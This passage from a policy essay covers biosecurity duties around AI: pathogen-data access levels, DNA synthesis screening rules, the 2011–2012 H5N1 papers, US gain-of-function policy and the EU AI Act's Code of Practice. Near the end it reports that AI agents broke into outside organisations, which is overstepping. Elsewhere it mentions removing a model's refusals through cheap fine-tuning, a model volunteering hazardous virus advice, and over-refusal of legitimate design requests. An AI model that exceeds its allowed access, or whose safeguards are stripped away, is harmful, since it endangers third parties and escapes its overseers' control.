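Some researchers would intervene even earlier by restricting the data models learn from. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data, a name that echoes laboratory biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open, with protection only for the narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast episode with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, puts the restricted share at about 1%.

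Controlling access to training data would place duties on people who never build a model, including the scientists who produce the data, the funders who pay for it and the people who run the databases that store it. They would have to decide who could see a dataset before anyone knew which models might be trained on it. Leaving one group of viruses out of Evo 2's training data weakened one set of abilities and spared the rest, which supports the idea. But the Evo 2 team made that choice voluntarily, and another developer with the same data could decide differently. Access controls would bind both developers, though only for data that is not already public.

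It is unclear whether 1% would be enough. NTI considers it an open question whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader set, and favours several levels of access matched to the risk. Trump and colleagues note that large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms may also contribute to advanced abilities once a developer combines them. A broader rule would cover more of that data but burden many more biologists.

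Access controls could also slow the response to an outbreak. A University of Virginia scientist who admires the proposal asked, in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response* (2026), how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Laboratories around the world needed data about a dangerous new virus immediately, and many had no existing relationship with whoever might have controlled access to that data. A system of data levels would need an emergency procedure that could admit such laboratories within hours, and someone with the authority to start it.

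## Checks by companies that make DNA to order

Controls on data and models govern information, but acting on that information still requires physical materials, which may include DNA or RNA that a company makes to order. Scientists buy such material online for vaccine development and basic research. The supplier can check an order the same way whether the customer consulted Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook. This is the main reason to give suppliers part of the duty to prevent misuse, and it makes them strong candidates for least-cost avoider.

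In 2006, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that policy focus on the point where a digital sequence becomes a physical substance. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers still regard this as the key place to intercept misuse. They cite work by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, which evaluated more than 200 other physical chokepoints and decided to focus further on this one.

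In synthesis screening, the supplier compares the order with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, checks that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the material, keeps a record, and reports suspicious orders to the authorities. People who develop vaccines and tests work with the same pathogens, so a match does not show bad intent. The customer check is meant to distinguish them from the rare buyer who means harm.

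The duty also extends to later transfers of the material. US health department guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that both suppliers and resellers verify each recipient of a sensitive sequence, and that everyone involved keep records of the transfer.

### Twenty years of voluntary checks

DNA suppliers began screening orders long before chat assistants existed. In 2002, scientists in New York State reported that they had made poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without a natural sample, and one of them said they meant it as a warning. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how a few companies then began to check orders with software and had a person follow up any match.

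A 2004 US law made it a serious crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, but it defined the virus so loosely that DNA suppliers feared an ordinary order might make them party to a felony. In 2006, seven firms formed a consortium, partly to reduce misuse and partly to lobby for clearer rules before anything bad happened. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

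Expert review was expensive from the beginning, and falling DNA prices left little margin to pay for it. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed a faster, cheaper automatic check with no human review. Critics said it was less effective than what many firms already did, and the suppliers withdrew it within months. Later that year, they and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which still sets the industry's common screening protocol.

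Reporting a customer to the police is also commercially awkward. Epstein and colleagues note that suppliers have to weigh warning signs against the need to keep customers' trust and protect their unpublished ideas, and that the industry has not yet settled how to do this. AI companies face the same difficulty when deciding whom to tell about a suspicious account.

### The US policy of November 2026

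In 2024 the US government made screening a condition of federal research funding, but relied largely on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. An executive order of May 2025 gave the White House 90 days to revise or replace those rules. The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains what the new policy requires.

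The policy applies to anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient. They must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory), only from certified suppliers. The requirements are being phased in and take full effect in October 2027.

To qualify, a supplier must screen orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An investigator could use those records to trace an order long after an AI company had deleted the conversation that led to it.

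A benchtop DNA synthesiser must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised. This control is the closest equivalent in biology to a safeguard inside an AI model, because the manufacturer has to build it in before the customer receives the machine.

The greatest improvement is in verification. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test the screening systems and the suppliers. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, "The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA").

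The penalties fall on the buyer. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. False statements can also lead to a case under the law against defrauding the government. A university therefore has good reason to have its purchasing office block purchases from suppliers the rules don't allow, which is easier than watching every researcher. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who welcomes the policy, expects it to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety staff.

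NIST may be the weak point. No supplier can qualify until NIST has verified a screening system, so a delay there would hold up everyone else. NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy warned that it has a lot to do in a short time without guaranteed funding.

### Whom the policy leaves out

The policy places no duty on privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. It encourages screening of all orders, but NTI points out that nothing enforces this. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The share of DNA orders that the policy doesn't cover could be larger, because drug companies are among the biggest buyers and pay for much of their own research.

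Many suppliers serve both groups and may find it simplest to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes they will. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for checks that its rivals can skip. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) call this a free-rider problem, in which careful suppliers bear the cost and the public gets less protection than those suppliers paid for. If checks added, say, $3 to a $100 order and customers chose on price, a careful firm would have to absorb the $3 or lose business. A law that applied to every supplier would remove that disadvantage.

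A future president could also revise the policy, since it rests on executive authority. For both reasons, NTI wants Congress to legislate.

### The June letter and the bills in Congress

The heads of the largest AI companies had asked Congress for such a law five months earlier. According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised the appeal, which appeared late on 3 June. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed it. So did Endy, Esvelt, former national security officials and executives of several DNA suppliers, including Emily Leproust, chief executive of Twist Bioscience.

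FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) calls for a law requiring DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to check orders and customers. It also calls for mandatory records so that investigators can trace threats the checks miss, and argues that knowing threats can be traced will deter people. Its signatories asked Congress to act during its current session and suggested that states consider their own rules, based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

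The letter is more careful about AI than readers might expect from its most famous signatories. It describes the evidence on present dangers as "genuinely mixed" and says that support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for his scepticism about claims made for AI, also signed. Three weeks later Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quoted the letter when he wrote to the White House science office, whose new screening policy was long overdue.

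Three federal bills were pending in early December 2026. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January. It would require the Commerce Department to regulate the security of DNA synthesis. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on it after its introduction. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

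H.R. 3029, the bill that has advanced furthest, would not compel anyone to act. The House passed it in July, and it is now before a Senate committee. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation", through voluntary standards. The bill would still be useful because it authorises $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031, according to BillTrack50. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately, but the funding could ease the shortage that worries Endy.

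Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. NTI wants the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 to combine them and aim for a law early in the next Congress. The law would cover every supplier, reseller and machine maker, whoever the customer is, and Commerce would have a year to write binding rules. Legislators in New York and California have also introduced screening bills. A state law might pass sooner, but suppliers ship across state lines, and differing state rules would cost them more than one national standard.

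### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

| Place | Measure | Who has to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Condition of federal funding | Funded researchers, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued; full force in October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of 2024 | Nobody; compliance is voluntary | Published |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
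| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, under rules that a regulator would set | Stalled |

The British guidance covers much the same practices as the American policy, including checks for benchtop machines, but it has no comparable means of enforcement, so its success depends on suppliers choosing to follow it. It was quick to issue and is easy to update.

The European proposal would require suppliers themselves to screen, whereas the American policy affects them only through their customers. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. Suppliers would also have to report suspicious transactions. If the EU adopts the act in this form, private European laboratories will buy from suppliers that are legally required to screen, while private American laboratories may buy from suppliers that are not.

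New Zealand's bill would create offences for suppliers that fail to comply with its screening rules. But the bill is also a broad reform of genetic technology law, and Mehta and Hopkins report that disagreement over genetically modified organisms has delayed all of it. Screening has attracted wide support elsewhere, so a separate bill might have had a better chance of passing.

National rules can affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They also estimate that rules covering the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. BGI, a large Chinese supplier, has already joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and attests that it follows the consortium's standards. The November policy gives suppliers a weaker incentive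 because it covers only part of the US market.

### Are AI companies passing on their burden?

The June letter asks Congress to regulate DNA suppliers and machine makers but does not request any new duty for AI developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in Fortune that the chief executives wanted safeguards against a threat "that their own technology has helped create". Critics could reasonably object that AI companies keep the income from their models while another industry, and the scientists who buy from it, pay for the precautions.

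Part of this objection is weakened by the fact that suppliers accepted the duty to screen about 20 years ago because of risks in their own product, and several of them signed the letter. They also have a commercial interest in a law, since it would make competitors bear costs that they already bear. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so the rules could protect established firms from new rivals. They recommend clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services, which would spare small suppliers from building their own systems. These concerns do not make it unfair to expect suppliers to know what they are selling and to whom.

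The objection is stronger where AI adds to the suppliers' work. AI-designed sequences have already prompted major suppliers to update their screening software. AI developers could reasonably help pay for such updates, or for NIST's testing, where $5 million a year is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. They can also contribute technology. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. The watermark is meant to make DNA suppliers more confident that what they ship is safe, and it will help more if other developers adopt it.

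AI developers would have their own duties even if the law on DNA screening were perfect. According to NTI, its head, Christine Wormuth, who signed the letter, has written that screening is "not the only guardrail we should rely on" and should be part of a layered defence that includes managed access to AI. Suppose suppliers stop 80 of every 100 harmful attempts and AI developers' safeguards, working independently, stop half of all attempts. Ten would get through. If the developers relied on the suppliers and dropped their safeguards, 20 would get through, doubling the harm even though the suppliers were as careful as before.

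Checks by AI companies and DNA suppliers also cover different situations. In Anthropic's bird flu case, the group probably had samples of the virus already, so a DNA supplier might never have heard from it, but Anthropic could at least see the researcher's requests. When someone uses a downloaded model, the DNA supplier may be the first outsider able to notice anything.

DNA suppliers and AI developers would each do their job better if they could warn each other. Zakaria and colleagues mention recent proposals for "safe-harbour" rules, which would legally protect suppliers that share information about suspicious orders. Lawmakers could extend that protection to an AI developer that has good evidence against a user and wants to alert the companies the user might buy from.

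## What is asked of researchers and their institutions

A DNA supplier can check that a customer works at a real laboratory, but it has no say over which experiments the laboratory runs. Scientists decide that with their institutions and funders. In the United States, many of the rules they follow took shape during a dispute over what someone else might do with the results of two bird flu studies. The official reviewers accepted that the scientists themselves meant well.

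### Two bird flu papers

In autumn 2011, two teams submitted papers on versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, had paid for both studies, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) noted.

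The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the papers. In December the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never made such a recommendation before. In an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members wrote that they had unanimously judged the possible harm from full publication to be greater than the benefits, and that scientists have a primary responsibility "to do no harm". The World Health Organization (WHO) was deeply concerned about misuse too, but wanted research on the virus to continue.

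Fouchier's team disagreed with the advice to omit details of its H5N1 study but sent Science a revised version, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. Nature's editor-in-chief, Philip Campbell, said he recognised the board's motives but considered the full details of flu research essential for public health.

The advice was not binding, so the journals could decide for themselves. According to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), they agreed to consider leaving out the details only if the government found a way to share them with the scientists who needed them. By March 2012 the government had not found one. Participants at a WHO meeting in February had asked who would qualify, who would run the system and whether anyone could keep the information confidential. They concluded that such a system could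 not be set up in time, and that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts anyway. AI companies face the same questions when they set up managed access, but they can close an account later, while a journal cannot take back a method it has sent to hundreds of laboratories.

The board met again in late March to consider revised papers, new evidence about the virus in nature and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health authorities watch for dangerous strains. They also feared that withholding the information would damage cooperation with countries where the virus circulates.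 The minority thought Fouchier's paper could be misused directly and that health authorities were not equipped to benefit from it soon. Both papers appeared within three months.

New facts explain part of the reversal. The failure to find a way to share the details probably explains some of the rest. It ruled out the compromise the board had favoured in December and left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing useful. The board later wrote that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

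### How each party saw its duty

Leading flu researchers took some responsibility in January 2012 by agreeing to pause this kind of work for 60 days. The board counted 36 of them and Lab Manager counted 39. The pause lasted about a year, according to the Science Media Centre. It showed that a small research community can restrain itself, although the two disputed studies were already finished when it began.

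In October 2012 Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that there had been enough time to review safety and that the work should resume. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute that funds much flu research, agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. But according to Medical News Today, he wrote that scientists had not yet fully met their responsibility to involve the public in the decision. His criticism was fair, but NIH shared the fault, because it had paid for both studies and the government consulted its advisory board about them only after the papers had gone to the journals.

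The journals accepted a duty to wait and listen, but would not withhold details from scientists with a legitimate need for them. The board recommended that institutions be the first to consider whether sensitive results need special handling, and that they catch such problems early in a project. Institutions are better placed to hold the main duty, because a university or funder can change an experiment before it creates anything dangerous, while an editor can only control the description of something that already exists.

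### Oversight rules from 2012 to 2026

The government published its first policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, the day the board reconvened. Federal agencies had to review projects they funded that involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could produce any of seven kinds of worrying result. They could ask for changes to the research, classify it or end the funding. A second policy in 2014 made institutions responsible for the first review. It also covered privately funded work on the listed pathogens and toxins if the institution received federal money for life sciences research.

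In October 2014 the government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added a review for grants that proposed to make such viruses more dangerous, as *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. A 2024 policy combined two existing sets of rules and covered more pathogens. In May 2025, just before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement. NIH suspended projects that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and ended some foreign ones, according to a University of Maine notice. Reason (2025) reported that by September the deadlines for the new rules had passed without a policy.

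The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that aims to make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways, does so, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the consequences for society could be serious. It has no list of pathogens, which closes a gap, because a list covers only the threats its writers thought of. For example, chikungunya, the subject of one of the grant applications in Anthropic's 2026 report, was not among the 15 agents listed in 2012.

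A drawback of a broad definition is that researchers must judge whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". If they judge wrongly, they can lose federal funding for up to five years. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would make the rules less clear. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy could impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Some scientists will probably avoid useful work because they cannot tell whether the definition covers it.

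The lead researcher must state in writing whether a proposal might qualify, keep checking as the work proceeds, and stop and report within 24 hours if the work may now qualify. The institution needs a review committee of at least five experts without conflicts of interest, annual training, and an official who certifies that each application is truthful. A new national body reviews borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern. A single false statement would have at most a 25% chance of being audited, and the chance that at least one of four was audited would be at most about 68%. Journals have no firm duty, though editors "could consider" a stricter review, so their position is roughly the same as in 2011.

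The committee members' employer has a conflict of interest, even if the members have none themselves, because it earns income from the grants they examine. Defra had a similar conflict at Pirbright. Outside audits matter because of conflicts like these.

In early December 2026 the system was still being built. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended in mid-November. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. Suspended projects stay suspended until the guidance and the national body are both in place.

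### Where AI-assisted work falls

Whether the July policy covers a project depends on the biology, the funding and the people involved. Using an AI model instead of a textbook to plan the experiment does not affect coverage.

| Work | Treatment under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Laboratory research with federal money | Full review, and no funding if it counts as dangerous gain-of-function |
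| Privately funded laboratory research at an institution that also receives federal life sciences money | The institution must identify such research and report it each year |
| Laboratory research at an institution with no federal money | Voluntary, though ignoring the policy may affect future eligibility for funds |
| Purely computational research, including AI models that design new agents | Not prohibited unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern |
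| A proposal to make something that a computer designed | Covered like any other laboratory research |

A privately funded company can therefore do work that a university could not do with a federal grant. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety and security. The Federal Select Agent Program is a partial exception, since it applies regardless of who funds the work, but it covers only certain pathogens and toxins. The July policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require legislation, and it leaves private funding to a working group.

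There is a good argument for exempting computational work from review. A digital design cannot infect anyone, most such work serves medicine, and a committee that had to approve every protein model would have little time for anything else. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration is also promoting AI in biotechnology through a national science programme. So far the administration has promised only a group of officials to monitor how AI and biology develop together.

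But the bird flu dispute was about information. In December 2011 the government's advisers thought a written method could be dangerous before anyone repeated the experiment. The July policy counts an "information hazard" among the serious consequences it is meant to prevent, yet its review usually begins only when someone proposes to make or alter an organism. By then a developer may have published the model or the design for anyone to download. Bettelheim and Owens reported that researchers from several universities have warned that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments, a practice that would not be accepted in other parts of the life sciences.

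NIH's proposed biosafety rules would leave the same gap. They would extend its current guidelines from genetically engineered material to biohazards in general, and require each institution to give a written assurance every four years. But the draft covers only research in laboratory settings (NIH, 2026), so a computer scientist who trains a genome model might never deal with a biosafety committee.

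Universities can close part of this gap. They could ask for a short review before anyone releases a model trained on sensitive pathogen data. The committee could also include someone who understands such models, since the July policy requires expertise in the life sciences but not in AI. Such a review would have been little trouble for the Evo 2 team, which had already consulted outside experts.

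### What the criminal law forbids

Research rules mostly threaten a scientist's funding. The criminal law applies to everyone, including people who have never had a grant.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans member states from developing, producing, acquiring or keeping biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty binds governments, so it also requires each one to prohibit the same conduct within its territory. Britain did so with the Biological Weapons Act 1974, and the United States with a 1990 law, now section 175 of its federal criminal code.

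Section 175 contains two main offences. The more serious one is knowingly developing, producing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation do so. It also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. The lesser offence, which Congress added in 2001, is knowingly possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system whose type or quantity is not reasonably justified by protective work, genuine research or another peaceful purpose. It carries up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the person planned an attack.

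The exception for peaceful purposes lets vaccine laboratories work with dangerous pathogens. It also means the law could not easily have settled Anthropic's five cases, because every project had a plausible medical or scientific aim. Asking a chat assistant about a pathogen is not possession of it, and a conversation with Claude does not show which pathogens someone has. The questions could become evidence of an attempt or a conspiracy, but prosecutors would also have to prove intent and, for an attempt, a substantial step towards the crime.

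AI companies' terms of use forbid more than the criminal law does. The main services ban any use of their models to develop biological weapons, and also conduct that is often lawful, such as sharing an account or evading a safeguard. A company can close an account within minutes on suspicion, while a prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, which may take months. The penalty is also milder, since a banned user may move to another service. Honest users can easily meet their duties under these terms, which are to describe their purpose truthfully, use only the access their institution has approved, and not let others use it.

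### When the user is to blame

A malicious user deserves most of the blame for an attack, but others may still deserve some, even though the attacker made a free choice and deceived the people who helped.

Criminal law comes close to that conclusion, because helpers usually commit a crime only if they knew what they were helping with. Section 175 punishes those who *knowingly* assist. Another federal law makes it a crime to give someone information about making a weapon of mass destruction, knowing that they intend to use it for a violent federal crime. A developer would probably commit neither offence if its model answered a skilled liar, but it would be at far greater legal risk if it learned of a customer's plan and kept the account open.

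Moral responsibility extends beyond the attacker, which is why the advisory board had reason to worry about the bird flu papers. The board and the journals asked how likely misuse was, how much the papers would contribute to it, and what would be lost by holding them back. A developer, a university and a DNA supplier can ask the same about the help they give. They should bear more blame the more they knew and the less burdensome the precaution they failed to take. Being deceived reduces their blame only if reasonable checks would not have exposed the lie.

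The July policy covers research with a substantial risk of a dangerous result, even if the scientist did not intend one. A researcher who follows an AI model's plan without checking it is still responsible for the experiment and has signed a statement about its risks. The institution is also responsible if it approved the work without reading the plan.

### Hazardous advice that nobody requested

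Suppose a doctoral student asks a chat assistant why a vaccine experiment keeps failing. The answer solves the problem but also suggests a change that would make the virus more dangerous. The student did nothing wrong by asking, and American law imposes no general duty on private citizens to report such an answer.

The student's first duty is to avoid acting on the suggestion. If it has already influenced the work, the institution's rules apply as they would to any other change of plan. Under the July policy, the lead researcher on a federally funded project must halt research that may have become dangerous gain-of-function, whether a person or an AI proposed the change.

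The student should also avoid spreading the answer. Posting a screenshot to embarrass the company would show the advice to people who had never thought of asking for it. It is better to tell the supervisor or biosafety officer, then report the problem privately to the developer, with enough detail to find the conversation. The board's 2012 report suggests how urgent this is. It listed four signs that a bird flu result may need special handling: it could cause substantial harm, the harm could come soon, medicines and vaccines are inadequate, and misuse would take little extra knowledge or skill. A student may be unable to judge any of these, so the institution should name someone who can.

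A user's duty depends on how much they understand. An experienced virologist who recognises a dangerous answer and ignores it has failed in a duty that a first-year student, who saw only a confusing paragraph, did not have. The developer caused the problem, not the users, and only the developer can stop the model from giving the next user the same advice.

Current agreements barely cover cases where a model gives a dangerous answer to an innocent question. OpenAI requires institutions to report suspected misuse and unauthorised access within 24 hours, but such an answer is neither. Developers could extend their reporting rules to these answers and promise not to suspend anyone who reports one in good faith. Without that promise, a student who depends on the model for a thesis has a reason not to report it.

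## How EU and US law divide the duties

Research rules and criminal law apply to the people who carry out an experiment, while the new AI laws apply mostly to the company that trained the model. The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. California and New York have narrower laws, and the US federal government relies mainly on voluntary promises.

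### Provider, downstream provider and deployer

The AI Act calls the developer of a model its provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Selling access over the internet and publishing the weights both count as placing a model on the market. A company that builds the model into its own product, such as an assistant for laboratory work, is a downstream provider.

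In the Act, a "deployer" is whoever uses an AI system in their work, such as a university that subscribes to the laboratory assistant. The word can mislead because most people would apply it to the company that offers the assistant.

According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the developer keeps the duties attached to the model, and the company that integrates it takes on those attached to the finished product. If the developer has explicitly excluded the EU from distribution, a company that brings the model there anyway becomes responsible for the model too.

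*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to give companies that integrate its model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". At minimum, this information must cover technical details, acceptable uses and facts about the training data. The minimum does not include the results of biological tests, so a company building a laboratory assistant on the model may never learn which dangerous abilities the developer found.

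### Models with systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of that part of the Act, defines this as risk that comes from the most advanced abilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Its examples include harm to public health. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. The Commission can add models below that threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it should be exempt. Open-weight models are not exempt from these duties.

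Computing power is a poor guide to biological danger. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) find the EU AI Act ambiguous about protein-design models such as ESM3, and conclude that it would be desirable to require their developers to assess and reduce dual-use risks. The European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose mainly if it was trained with a large amount of computing power and generates language, images or video. A model that produces only proteins or DNA does not fit that description well.

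The same problem affects people who modify models. They become providers only if they significantly change what the model can do or the systemic risk it poses, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The usual indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Someone who stripped out the model's refusals with a thousandth of the original computing power would use 10²² operations, less than 1/300 of that amount.

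The rule exempts ordinary projects, but it also exempts the modifier most likely to make a model dangerous. The indicator is not binding, so the Commission could still decide that such a change was significant. But an anonymous person who wants a dangerous model will not register as a provider, so the original developer has to anticipate the modification before release.

### How the Code of Practice treats biological risk

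Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission accepted as one way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

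The Code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must assess. One is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks "or accidents", either by making them much easier for malicious people or by increasing the damage such people could do. This is broader than the companies' own thresholds, which concern help to novices. A model that helped only trained virologists would fall within the Code's definition if it helped them do something far worse. By including accidents, the Code also covers some of the biosafety problems that GovAI thinks policymakers neglect.

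A signatory must define measurable levels of biological risk by what its model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. It must then test the model as thoroughly as a plausible attacker would, which can mean further training or extra computing power. Under the Code, uplift trials are an acceptable method, and 20 working days is long enough for most evaluations. A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes much longer than that, so developers will mostly rely on written tests.

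The developer may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. The Code does not define "acceptable", so two companies could reach different decisions from the same results and both comply. But they would have to justify those decisions to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Under the Code, safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, taking into account how the company distributes the model. For open weights, this includes attempts to train the safeguards away. The Code's examples include filtering training data, screening requests and limiting access to vetted users. Its introduction encourages developers to reduce biosecurity risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but no measure limits mistaken refusals, so a developer whose model refused a third of legitimate protein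 design requests could still comply.

The Code normally requires outside evaluation. A developer can skip it if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. Evaluators must be financially independent of the developer and have access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Critics of Claude Mythos 5.1 wanted a published outside assessment, but the Code would not necessarily have given them one, because developers send the full report to the AI Office and publish at most a summary.

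That report must include the test results, at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant evaluation, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. Developers must update it at least every six months for their most capable models, unless little has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them. The random samples let officials check whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it refused to answer.

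The Code also covers how responsibility for risk is divided within a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses four roles: overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. In a large company that follows the Code's model arrangement, the executive who monitors risk cannot also run research or product development. Spratt recommended a similar separation for Merial at Pirbright.

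### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission spent the first year of the rules on general-purpose models helping companies to comply, and gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

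The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and says there were more than 30 recipients.

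The first public test of these powers concerns hacking. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations in the summer, the AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and demanded more. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The answers could also set a standard for biology, since the same provisions apply.

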